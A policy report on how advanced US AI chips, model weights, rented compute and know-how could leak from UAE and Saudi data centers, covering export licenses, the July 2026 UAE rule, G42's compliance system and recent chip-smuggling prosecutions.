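# Five ways Gulf-hosted frontier AI compute could leak, and what guards against each

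## What Gulf-hosted AI compute is and five ways it could leak

Gulf-hosted AI compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence in data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. American technology companies and state-backed Gulf firms are building it together. The land, electricity and much of the money come from the Gulf. The processors, usually called advanced AI chips, come from American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, and are powerful enough to fall under US export controls. The US government allows their export under licenses and, for the UAE, under a rule of July 2026.

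Much of the debate in Washington over these projects is about "leakage to China", a phrase that covers too many different risks. This report separates five, and physical security at the data center helps with only one or two of them. Someone can smuggle out chips or copy a trained AI model. A Chinese company can rent the machines remotely. An engineer can change employers and take what they learned from years of training models. The Gulf states can also keep what they have and become AI powers themselves, which need not involve China.

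### What is inside

An AI data center is a hall of near-identical cabinets with a very large power supply. Nvidia's GB300, the chip planned for Abu Dhabi, comes in systems of 72. The market research firm TrendForce estimates that one system draws about 140 kilowatts. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) calculates from this that 100,000 chips, or roughly 1,400 systems, need about 196 megawatts. Builders usually give the size of a site in megawatts. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) can power about half a million chips.

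The AI models that run on the chips may be worth more than the chips. A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training sets those numbers and takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Using them to answer a request is called inference and takes far less time. Companies such as OpenAI don't publish the weights of their strongest models, because anyone who copies these closed weights can run the model. The official Emirati announcement of the Abu Dhabi cluster, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), promises "low latency inferencing", which means quick answers for users nearby. To provide those answers from Abu Dhabi, a company has to put a copy of the weights there.

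The site also runs customers' jobs, which are the programs and data that customers send to the machines. Its staff include technicians, who replace broken parts and can touch the chips, and administrators, whose accounts let them see and change what the machines are doing even if they never enter the hall. If a customer trains a model there, the site may also have engineers who know how to rescue a training run that is going wrong, which is a scarce skill.

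### Four roles

A company like Google can own a data center, fill it with its own chips, run it and be its biggest user. In the Gulf, these four roles tend to fall to different firms. The building's owner controls the land, the doors and the loading dock. The chips' owner can move or sell them within the terms of the export. The operator runs the systems and holds the administrator accounts. The customer pays for computing time and decides what the chips compute. Custody, meaning actual control over chips or weights, depends on who holds the building, the administrator accounts and the encryption keys, which may be different parties.

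One example is Stargate UAE, the first cluster planned for Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI company G42 is building it through a subsidiary, Khazna, and paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42. Two US companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are to operate the cluster on this Emirati-owned site, with chips from Nvidia and network security from Cisco.

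It was less clear who would own the chips when the deals were announced. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility that G42 would own the entire cluster while the American companies had exclusive rights to rent their portions. It also noted that the US government might fear a single national project gathering all the chips on the site. Ownership is clearer at a sister site in the United States, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

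In Saudi Arabia, the host does more of the work itself. Humain, the AI company of the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, borrows money to buy chips and sells computing capacity on them, so its data centers are host-operated sites. One buyer, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026), is Nebius, a cloud company that rents computing time to others. Humain does not necessarily know who Nebius's customers at Neom are.

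### What is running and what is still a plan

The plan for Abu Dhabi dates from 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt UAE-US AI Campus on ten square miles, which G42 would build and several US companies would help operate. The campus's computing time was for US hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft) and approved cloud providers. A preliminary agreement allowed the UAE 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies with data centers there, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*.

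Just Security put the campus's eventual capacity at up to 2.5 million chips, which is five years of imports at 500,000 a year. G42's fifth would be 100,000 chips a year, as many as the first phase of Stargate UAE. The country may not be able to power all of this. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of current Emirati electricity demand, so the 5 gigawatts are best read as an ambition.

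Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt part of that campus. In May 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* scheduled the first 200 megawatts for 2026; the partners had not yet finalized the rest. As of 26 October 2026, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start within the year but had not named a date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). On 17 November IT Business Net, in text from a press-release wire, still described them as "supposed to be live this year". As of early December, there is no public confirmation that the cluster is running.

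Saudi Arabia has less capacity planned at any one site but more in service. AMD, Cisco and Humain are already serving customers on systems with AMD's MI355X chip and plan up to 250 megawatts more from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Humain plans another 84 megawatts with Nvidia, 50 of them for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That is about 27,000 chips, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

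The larger Saudi sites are still under construction or out to tender. Humain and its partner DataVolt have begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's September article *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October, Humain was still looking for a contractor for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

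The company is aiming for more than 6 gigawatts in total and says it is on schedule despite the war with Iran, according to the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) ("Gulf data center projects go ahead despite the risks of war"). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) compares two loans from November, one for chips for about 25 megawatts and the other for grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt, or up to 40 times as much. So most of the chips that could leak from the big new campuses are not there yet, and much of the evidence on how leaks happen has to come from elsewhere.

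The war has also changed the Emirati plan. After the US and Israel struck Iran, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The UAE will probably have a network of data centers across the country instead of one campus, according to a Reuters report of 11 September, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

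This dispersal is likely but not official. Four of the six people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters described it, all anonymously. Construction of the first phase is to continue near Al Dhafra Air Base, with some added protection against air attack. Officials are also considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not find out how close a new master plan was.

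Dispersal affects the risk of leakage because several sites have more loading docks and administrators than one, and because foreign inspectors can't expect easy access to a hall inside a mountain that holds Emirati military data. A missile strike that wrecks a data center is a serious loss but not a leak, because the owners lose the chips and nobody else gains them.

### The five channels

A channel is a route by which something of strategic value passes from US control to another party. Channels differ in what leaves, what form it takes, who gains, and whether anyone can notice or reverse the loss.

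| Channel | What leaves, and in what form | Who gains | Can anyone notice it? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (diversion) | Processors, in servers or loose in boxes | Whoever takes delivery, for instance a Chinese company | Yes, by counting | Seldom, once they are across a border |
| Closed weights | Copied files | Anyone with enough chips to run the model | Not by counting, since the original stays | No |
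| Rented computing time (remote access) | Results of the computation, over a network | A customer who may not buy the chips | Only by knowing who the customer really is | Access can end, but the customer keeps the results |
| Training know-how | Methods, code and data recipes, in documents and in people's heads | Partner firms and whoever hires their engineers next | Hardly; it looks like ordinary teamwork | No |
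| Gulf capability | Nothing need leave; control settles with the host | The Emirati or Saudi state | Largely, since much of it is declared policy | In part, by holding back new chips and support |

The sharpest contrast is between chips and weights. A stolen chip is missing afterwards, so an auditor with a list of serial numbers can in principle detect the theft. Copying a set of weights leaves the original in place and working as before, so the only traces are indirect, such as an odd entry in an access log. Recovering a stolen copy doesn't show that the leak is contained, because there may be other copies.

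Remote access is harder to picture as a leak because data centers ordinarily sell it. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025, "You don't actually need to own the chips." A developer in China who rents a few thousand chips for three months may have a trained model at the end, and keeps it even if the operator closes the account.

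Stolen weights let someone run one model, which will be out of date within a year or so. Know-how is useful for longer, because someone who has learned to train such a model can make the next one. Using either requires chips, which could be bought from smugglers or rented from a Gulf data center, so two modest leaks can add up to a large one.

The fifth channel requires no smuggling or spying, and what one side sees as a leak is close to the stated purpose of the deal. OpenAI presents Stargate UAE as part of a program to help governments "build sovereign AI capability". Georgia Adamson of the CSIS Wadhwani AI Center, another Washington research group, gave The Cipher Brief reasons for concern unrelated to China: these are non-democratic states with a history of surveillance, and "today's allies are potentially tomorrow's competitors". Just Security listed trying to seize the chips among the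 options open to a Gulf government that had become unhappy with the arrangement.

### Several risks in one breath

Critics of the deals seldom distinguish between these channels. Lawfare summarizes the security debate as a worry that chips will be "diverted to or accessed remotely by China", which combines two of them. Soon after, one sentence groups the growth of the Gulf states' own AI capabilities with diversion to China, theft of American intellectual property and misuse of advanced models. The article then offers conditions on the Emirati and Saudi companies that receive the chips as a single remedy for all four.

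Members of Congress were even vaguer. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "is actively seeking indirect access to our top tech", in a post that The Cipher Brief quoted. Indirect access could mean a smuggled server, a rented one or a copied model. A group of Senate Democrats asked for guardrails to keep sensitive technology from leaking to China and Russia, which could also cover any of the three.

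Loose wording does harm because no single safeguard works against every kind of leak. In its reply to critics, the U.S. Department of Commerce cited an Emirati commitment to "stringent measures to prevent diversion and ensure controlled access to technology", and the concrete step it named was better checks on who uses the computing time. These measures address smuggling and rental, but they do little about an administrator who copies weights and nothing about what Emirati engineers learn from American colleagues. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, as The Straits Times notes, but even full compliance would not affect the fifth channel.

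People can make the same mistake about physical security. Adamson visited a data center in the UAE and found its controls robust in many ways, and many such sites bar Chinese nationals from entering. That rule makes it harder to carry out a chip or plug in a drive, but a customer who rents the chips over a network doesn't need to enter the site.

Egan thinks inspections, and perhaps location tracking on the chips, can manage smuggling "pretty well", and worries more about access through the cloud. Suppose an inspector finds all 100,000 chips in the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. No chips have been diverted, but a shell company could still be renting a thousand of them, and someone could already have stolen a copy of the model weights.

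## Who controls the chips under the 2025 licenses and the July 2026 UAE rule

An export license permits a particular sale, and the US government can attach conditions that last after delivery, such as inspections, reports or a say in who uses the chips. Until July 2026, licensing was its main legal means of controlling American chips in the Gulf. A new rule then let the Emirati government, G42 and eight US companies receive chips in the UAE without a license, so there is no longer a license to attach conditions to. Saudi buyers still need a license.

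### The November 2025 licenses

On 19 November 2025 the US government authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, about a third of what the first phase of Stargate UAE needs. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, promised to monitor compliance but was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so the approvals apparently came before the two sides had settled the details.

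Commerce did not publish the requirements. In January 2026 Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged it to publish them, arguing that chipmakers and data center operators could not plan around a "vague mandate". Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports one license condition unrelated to security, which required the Gulf side to match every dollar spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar spent in the United States.

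The best public guide to the security terms comes from another Saudi case. KAUST, a research university, runs a supercomputer called Shaheen III on licensed American chips. Alvarez & Marsal, the consulting firm that Commerce approved as the outside security monitor, describes the arrangement in *Verifying the Stack* (2026). KAUST's license required controls on AI models, screening of how people use the machine, and rules for handling data. To meet these requirements, the university adapted an evaluation committee it had run since 2009.

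The white paper sorts such controls under six headings:

- the building and its network
- customers and what they run
- staff
- ownership and foreign influence
- the supply chain, including an inventory by serial number
- monitoring and reporting

This is a proposal for future licenses, based on experience with individually negotiated ones, so it does not prove that G42's or Humain's license contained all six. Alvarez & Marsal also discloses an interest. Its team helped design G42's compliance system while at another firm, and the paper recommends a permanent role for outside monitors.

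### G42's compliance system

G42 keeps its controlled chips inside what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, which it says it developed under the guidance of the US and Emirati governments. It lists access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and segregation, and says these controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security measures. The company release *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, carried by AAP, describes the system as "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines, which leaves open whether BIS itself inspected and approved it.

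In February 2026 G42 said it would add a "common operating picture" that continuously shows where the chips are, who controls them and what use they are authorized for. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told Congress the same month that this would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in the UAE in breach of export rules, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). G42 also wants to track cryptographically how computing time is used, but its announcement gives no technical details.

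In February the framework was still a plan. The National (2026) quoted G42's "intent to develop and implement" it. Alvarez & Marsal credits the framework with two AI models, Med42 and Jais 2, but G42 released them in October 2023 and December 2025, before it announced the framework. They are therefore not evidence that the monitoring works.

The system's value depends on several details that G42 has not disclosed. It has not said who in Washington can see the operating picture, whether the picture shows customers' names or only the chips' locations, or who holds the administrator accounts behind it. If the picture depends on logs that G42's own administrators can edit, American officials are trusting those administrators, however good the software is. Even less is public about Humain's arrangements.

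### What the July 2026 rule changed

Until July 2026, US export rules placed the UAE in Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Federal Register rule effective 10 July 2026, moved it to Country Group A:5, alongside South Korea and many European states. Approved users in the UAE can now receive many military and dual-use goods without an individual license.

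BIS enforces its license requirement for the most advanced AI chips only in certain D groups and against companies with a parent in China and some other countries. The UAE had just left the relevant D group, which would ordinarily have ended enforcement there for other companies. To keep the requirement in place, BIS used a worldwide one in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains. The Trump administration otherwise declines to enforce that Biden-era rule, which also contains a control on closed weights.

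Chips for the UAE still need a license unless the final recipient and every end user are on a new list called Supplement No. 8. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises that exporters have to check every end user, not just the purchaser.

| Approved users | How long | What else the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | No expiry date | Many military and dual-use goods; excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
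| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Until 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise | Chips and servers only |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No expiry date | Many other controlled goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding data centers |

Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters that these users no longer need licenses for AI chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) states that BIS must approve each recipient by name, contrary to some coverage that called the goods license-free for the whole country. A private Emirati company that wants Nvidia's best chips today still has to apply.

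For those on the list, though, the rule places few controls on who handles the chips and no limit on quantity. The buyer and any intermediary need not be on the list, as long as the final recipient and the end users are. The entries for G42 and Core42 give no addresses, so BIS has approved the two companies rather than specific data halls that someone has inspected. That matters more if the Emirati campus becomes a network of sites.

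The approval's coverage of G42 is also somewhat unclear. For the US companies, the list includes all subsidiaries, but for G42 it includes only G42 Cloud Technology. It omits Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building Stargate UAE. This makes no difference as long as Khazna only owns the building, but it could matter if Khazna took delivery of chips itself.

The list can grow quickly. To join, a company asks BIS for an advisory opinion, and the commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will consider the applicant's ability to comply and its record. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, is not on the list, but BIS intends to look favorably on license applications involving it.

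Part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts certain users and uses, still applies to everyone, even those on the list. Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China still need a license, even if that company is in Abu Dhabi. An exporter may also need a license when someone uses the chips to train an AI model for such a company, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that under these rules "knowing" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot ignore warning signs.

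Part 744 makes certain dealings illegal. Violations would be discovered through logs, inspections and quarterly reports, which license conditions can require of the operator. For a listed company, the July rule keeps the prohibition but removes the license conditions that could have required this evidence.

No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has the UAE's new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 received the same approval on the same day in 2025, but eight months later only Humain still needed a license for its next chips. This difference may not last, as Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf countries.

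### Chips already delivered

Before the rule changed, only a "first batch" of chips, of unstated size, had reached G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The rule does not mention the conditions on those chips. Just Security treats the conditions as no longer in force, along with the licenses' limits on remote access from China.

The general regulations support that reading. Section 750.7(i) of the Export Administration Regulations releases exporters, and foreign recipients who agreed to license conditions, from those conditions once the same goods can be exported without a license. On a plain reading, G42's conditions lapsed on 10 July 2026 for delivered chips as well as new ones. This is arguable because the exemption covers only named users and G42's place on the list is temporary. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on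 the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to assess whether existing licensed shipments can "be restructured" under an exception, which suggests that the firm does not consider the switch automatic. The conditions on G42's first chips have probably ended, though the July rule does not confirm it, while Humain's conditions still apply.

Other promises do not depend on a license. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, it took a board seat and gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment from its operations. But Microsoft holds the audit rights, and as an investor in G42 it may be slower than a regulator to report a problem.

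G42 also has a practical reason to keep its compliance system running, because BIS will look at its record if it has to reapply in April 2027. That gives American officials some influence over G42 for now, although they could do less about a breach than under a license that spelled out G42's duties.

### Three kinds of site

The list determines who may receive chips. After that, control depends largely on who runs the machines, and less public information is available about this.

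| | US cloud company's own site | G42-built site with US operators | Host-operated site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Amazon Web Services in the UAE | Stargate UAE | G42's own clusters; Humain in Saudi Arabia |
| Who has the building | The US company, as owner or tenant | G42, through Khazna | The host firm or its landlord |
| Who owns the chips | Normally the US company | Not public; G42 probably has some | Normally the host firm |
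| Who holds administrator accounts | Normally the US company | Presumably OpenAI and Oracle; the split is not public | Normally the host firm |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The US company or its customers | Not public | Not public |

At a US company's own site, Washington can act through the parent company. In June 2026, for example, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most capable models for all foreign nationals, according to Alvarez & Marsal. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models worldwide the same day. By July it had begun restoring access for vetted users, and the directive was in litigation.

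Alvarez & Marsal concludes from this that access through an American cloud is fragile, and that a country is better off with computing capacity inside its own verified boundary. That is good advice for a government in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, but the same fragility gives Washington a reason to prefer US-operated sites, where it can order an American company to stop a service within hours. At a host-operated site, Washington would have to persuade the host to stop the service or threaten to withhold the next shipment.

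It is less clear who controls the chips at Stargate UAE. Its planned operators, OpenAI and Oracle, are both on the list, so either could import the chips itself. But TNW reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online. He said this two months after G42 received its own license, so at least some of the chips probably belong to G42. The 35,000 chips under that license would not be enough to fill the 200-megawatt phase.

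G42 also says its Regulated Technology Environment will govern all the advanced chips it deploys. If that includes Stargate UAE, an Emirati compliance system will cover machines that American companies run. G42 would then need either logs from OpenAI and Oracle or some administrator access of its own. If G42 had that access, the site would be less American-operated than the partners' description implies. No one has published a breakdown of who holds the accounts and keys, and "US-operated" for now describes the plan.

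At a host-operated site, the host's administrators can normally create accounts, change logs and read what is on the machines. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chips work on it, can prevent them from reading a customer's data. Alvarez & Marsal calls it a promising way to verify what runs on the chips without exposing the data, but adds that the operator must still check who uses the machines and for what. The encryption that stops a host from reading a US company's weights may also stop it from seeing what a front company is training.

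### How much oversight is left

Just Security argues that the rule gives G42 "near-unfettered access" to the best American AI technology while the US gets little in return. US officials now have less visibility into Emirati data centers and less legal authority over them, which Just Security believes makes it easier for China to use the chips and harder to protect model weights from theft. It also finds no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia.

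The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents the change as recognition of an ally. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support in the war with Iran. These are reasons to trust the Emirati government, but they have little bearing on who rents chips from Core42. In the rule itself, BIS gives more relevant reasons, saying that the UAE has an effective export control system and that a BIS export control officer in the country works with the local authorities.

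Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, rejected the criticism and called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). When G42 announced its monitoring plan in February, he had argued that companies should engineer trust "directly into the compute layer". His claim that security will improve could be right if the plan works, because American officials could learn more from a continuous display than from an occasional inspection under a license.

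The description "near-unfettered" leaves out Part 744 and the April expiry date, but Just Security has the stronger argument about the conditions themselves. The rule does not require G42 to run the monitoring system, show it to anyone or let inspectors in. The replacement is voluntary and was unfinished in February.

BIS is also short of enforcement staff, as its chief has said, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). It therefore depends more than most agencies on companies that are required to report to it. BIS estimates that the rule will spare it about 50 license applications a year across all goods, and it estimates the paperwork savings at $950.

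### Turning G42 into a US company

BIS says that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The rule does not define the phrase, which could mean incorporation in the United States, a majority of American shareholders, an American headquarters or an American parent. The rule uses a different term, "U.S.-headquartered", for the eight companies on the permanent part of the list. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised a company "mostly owned by U.S. investors", which would fit the shareholder meaning.

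The deadline is also less strict than it looks, because the requirement that G42 become American appears only in the rule's explanatory preamble. Under the binding text, the approval expires on 6 April unless BIS gives notice. BIS could therefore extend the approval even if G42 had changed very little, or let it lapse even if G42 had been sold. If it lapses, G42 can use the same 30-day procedure as any other applicant.

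In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) ("Wall Street Journal: G42 explores selling shares to American investors") relayed a report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares. By September, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TNW. The options included an American majority shareholder or a new company in the United States. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. Microsoft, the US private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala already own stakes.

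American ownership would give Washington more influence. A US parent could appoint the board and choose who runs security, and American courts and regulators could demand its records. A cloud company with majority ownership might put its own administrators in charge, while a group of financial investors would be more likely to leave the existing staff in place.

If G42 became American-owned, the buildings would remain in the UAE under Emirati law, and the same technicians could keep working in them. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42 today, could keep influence through a minority stake or the government contracts the company depends on. G42 could also still rent chips to customers whose owners it had failed to check, as any US company could.

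The decision will also be political. TNW reported that Democrats at a February hearing raised a deal, made months before the chip approvals, in which a firm with ties to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Helberg rejected any connection, and nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. But the rule contains no definition, so the administration can decide for itself whether G42 has become American enough.

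If BIS let the approval lapse, G42 would need new permission for more chips, but the rule does not require G42 to return the chips it already has.

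## Smuggling chips out of a Gulf data center

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that anyone has taken chips from a data center in the UAE or Saudi Arabia and sent them to China. But diversion, the physical movement of exported chips to a forbidden place or user, is a large business. In the cases US prosecutors have brought, the smuggling routes run mainly through Southeast Asia. The biggest case is relevant to the Gulf because the smugglers allegedly got past people who had come to count the machines.

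### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers full of Nvidia chips to China. The servers' manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer of California, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The accused were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, one of its managers in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

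The scheme needed a buyer that could place large orders without looking suspicious. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers in its own name. The company, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records that named Company-1 as the end user to get the orders past the manufacturer's controls.

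The route from the United States to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1 looked like normal trade. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went this way.

The real servers were already in China when the manufacturer's compliance staff asked to see them. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that in August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, which prosecutors say were replicas.

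The US Commerce Department sent its own inspector in December 2025. On the eve of the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto dummies and boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first made investigators suspicious, but the footage became part of the evidence.

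Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. Sun's plea gives this case the strongest evidence of the recent ones, although the allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

### Which steps would work at a campus

| Step | With a little-known buyer | At a known Gulf campus |
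|---|---|---|
| A front company orders the chips | Works if the seller doesn't look closely | Hard, since US officials know the big buyers by name |
| False papers name a local end user | Works until someone visits | Weak for installed chips, possible for a shipment that goes through an intermediary |
| A shipping firm repacks the servers | Easy in a rented warehouse | Possible before installation, or with spare parts |
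| Dummies replace the servers | Allegedly fooled an audit in 2025 | Could work in a storeroom, not in a running hall |

A campus is protected from smuggling mostly because its machines are switched on. A dummy server draws no power and can't run a customer's job. If a rack disappeared from a hall that OpenAI was using, OpenAI would lose computing time and could see the gap from its own consoles. Chips still in their crates lack this protection. Any that reach Stargate UAE before its halls have power will sit in storage, much as Company-1's servers were supposed to.

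Repairs are another weak point. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some fail every week, so technicians have an ordinary reason to carry hardware out of the hall. A technician could report a working part as faulty and remove it openly. Stealing chips this way would be slow, and strict records of returned parts would slow it further.

Other prosecutions show how flimsy a front can be when nobody knows the buyer. In a Florida case, a firm called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a real-estate deal, allegedly bought processors for China, and the US Department of Justice accuses the defendants of creating fake contracts. In Houston, a warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, for allegedly sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China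 through third countries. The charges, set out in the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), also involve false paperwork.

Sellers sometimes catch these buyers. In one case, three people allegedly tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million in the names of Thai companies. Nvidia and Super Micro alerted law enforcement, The Daily Signal reported, and the purchase appeared to fail.

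Large companies may smuggle chips too. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent out to Chinese companies. US officials suspect that it smuggled some of them into China, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Nobody has proved this. As one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia, Megaspeed resembled a Gulf data center company more closely than a Florida realtor does.

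### Traders in Dubai

A leak through Dubai would probably bypass the campuses. The city is a re-export hub, with many trading companies that buy goods to sell abroad. A trader could order a few servers, name a local company as the user and ship them on to China. This is the Company-1 method on a smaller scale, and guards at a data hall in Abu Dhabi could not stop it.

Since the July rule lets intermediaries handle chips meant for an approved user, a dishonest trader could also claim to be buying for G42. An exporter can check that claim by asking G42.

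Documented chip smuggling has taken routes other than Gulf data centers. In the five US cases that EconoTimes compares, the chips passed through Southeast Asia. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, traces chips through university purchases, shipments across Southeast Asia and a large importer that US officials were already examining. If a Dubai case comes to court, it will be evidence about Emirati customs checks more than about security at the new campuses.

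Chip smuggling from Gulf data centers may become more likely. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Smugglers who lose their Southeast Asian routes will look for others, and Dubai has the traders and shipping lines they would need.

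### How many chips reach China

The newest estimate, dated 4 December 2026, comes from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Based on the firm's own data, it estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At two kilowatts per chip, that would be 750,000 of the GB300s planned for Abu Dhabi. Older chips use less power, so the actual number of chips is probably higher.

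Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI started with indictments and investigative reporting, which together point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. That is roughly the low end of Epoch's range. The high end is much less certain because it depends on how much smuggling goes undetected.

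An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) used a different method and put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 chips and listings for loose cards around 400, which implied about 100,000 H100s in total. The researchers called these data patchy. A seller can advertise chips it doesn't have, and two sellers can advertise the same shipment.

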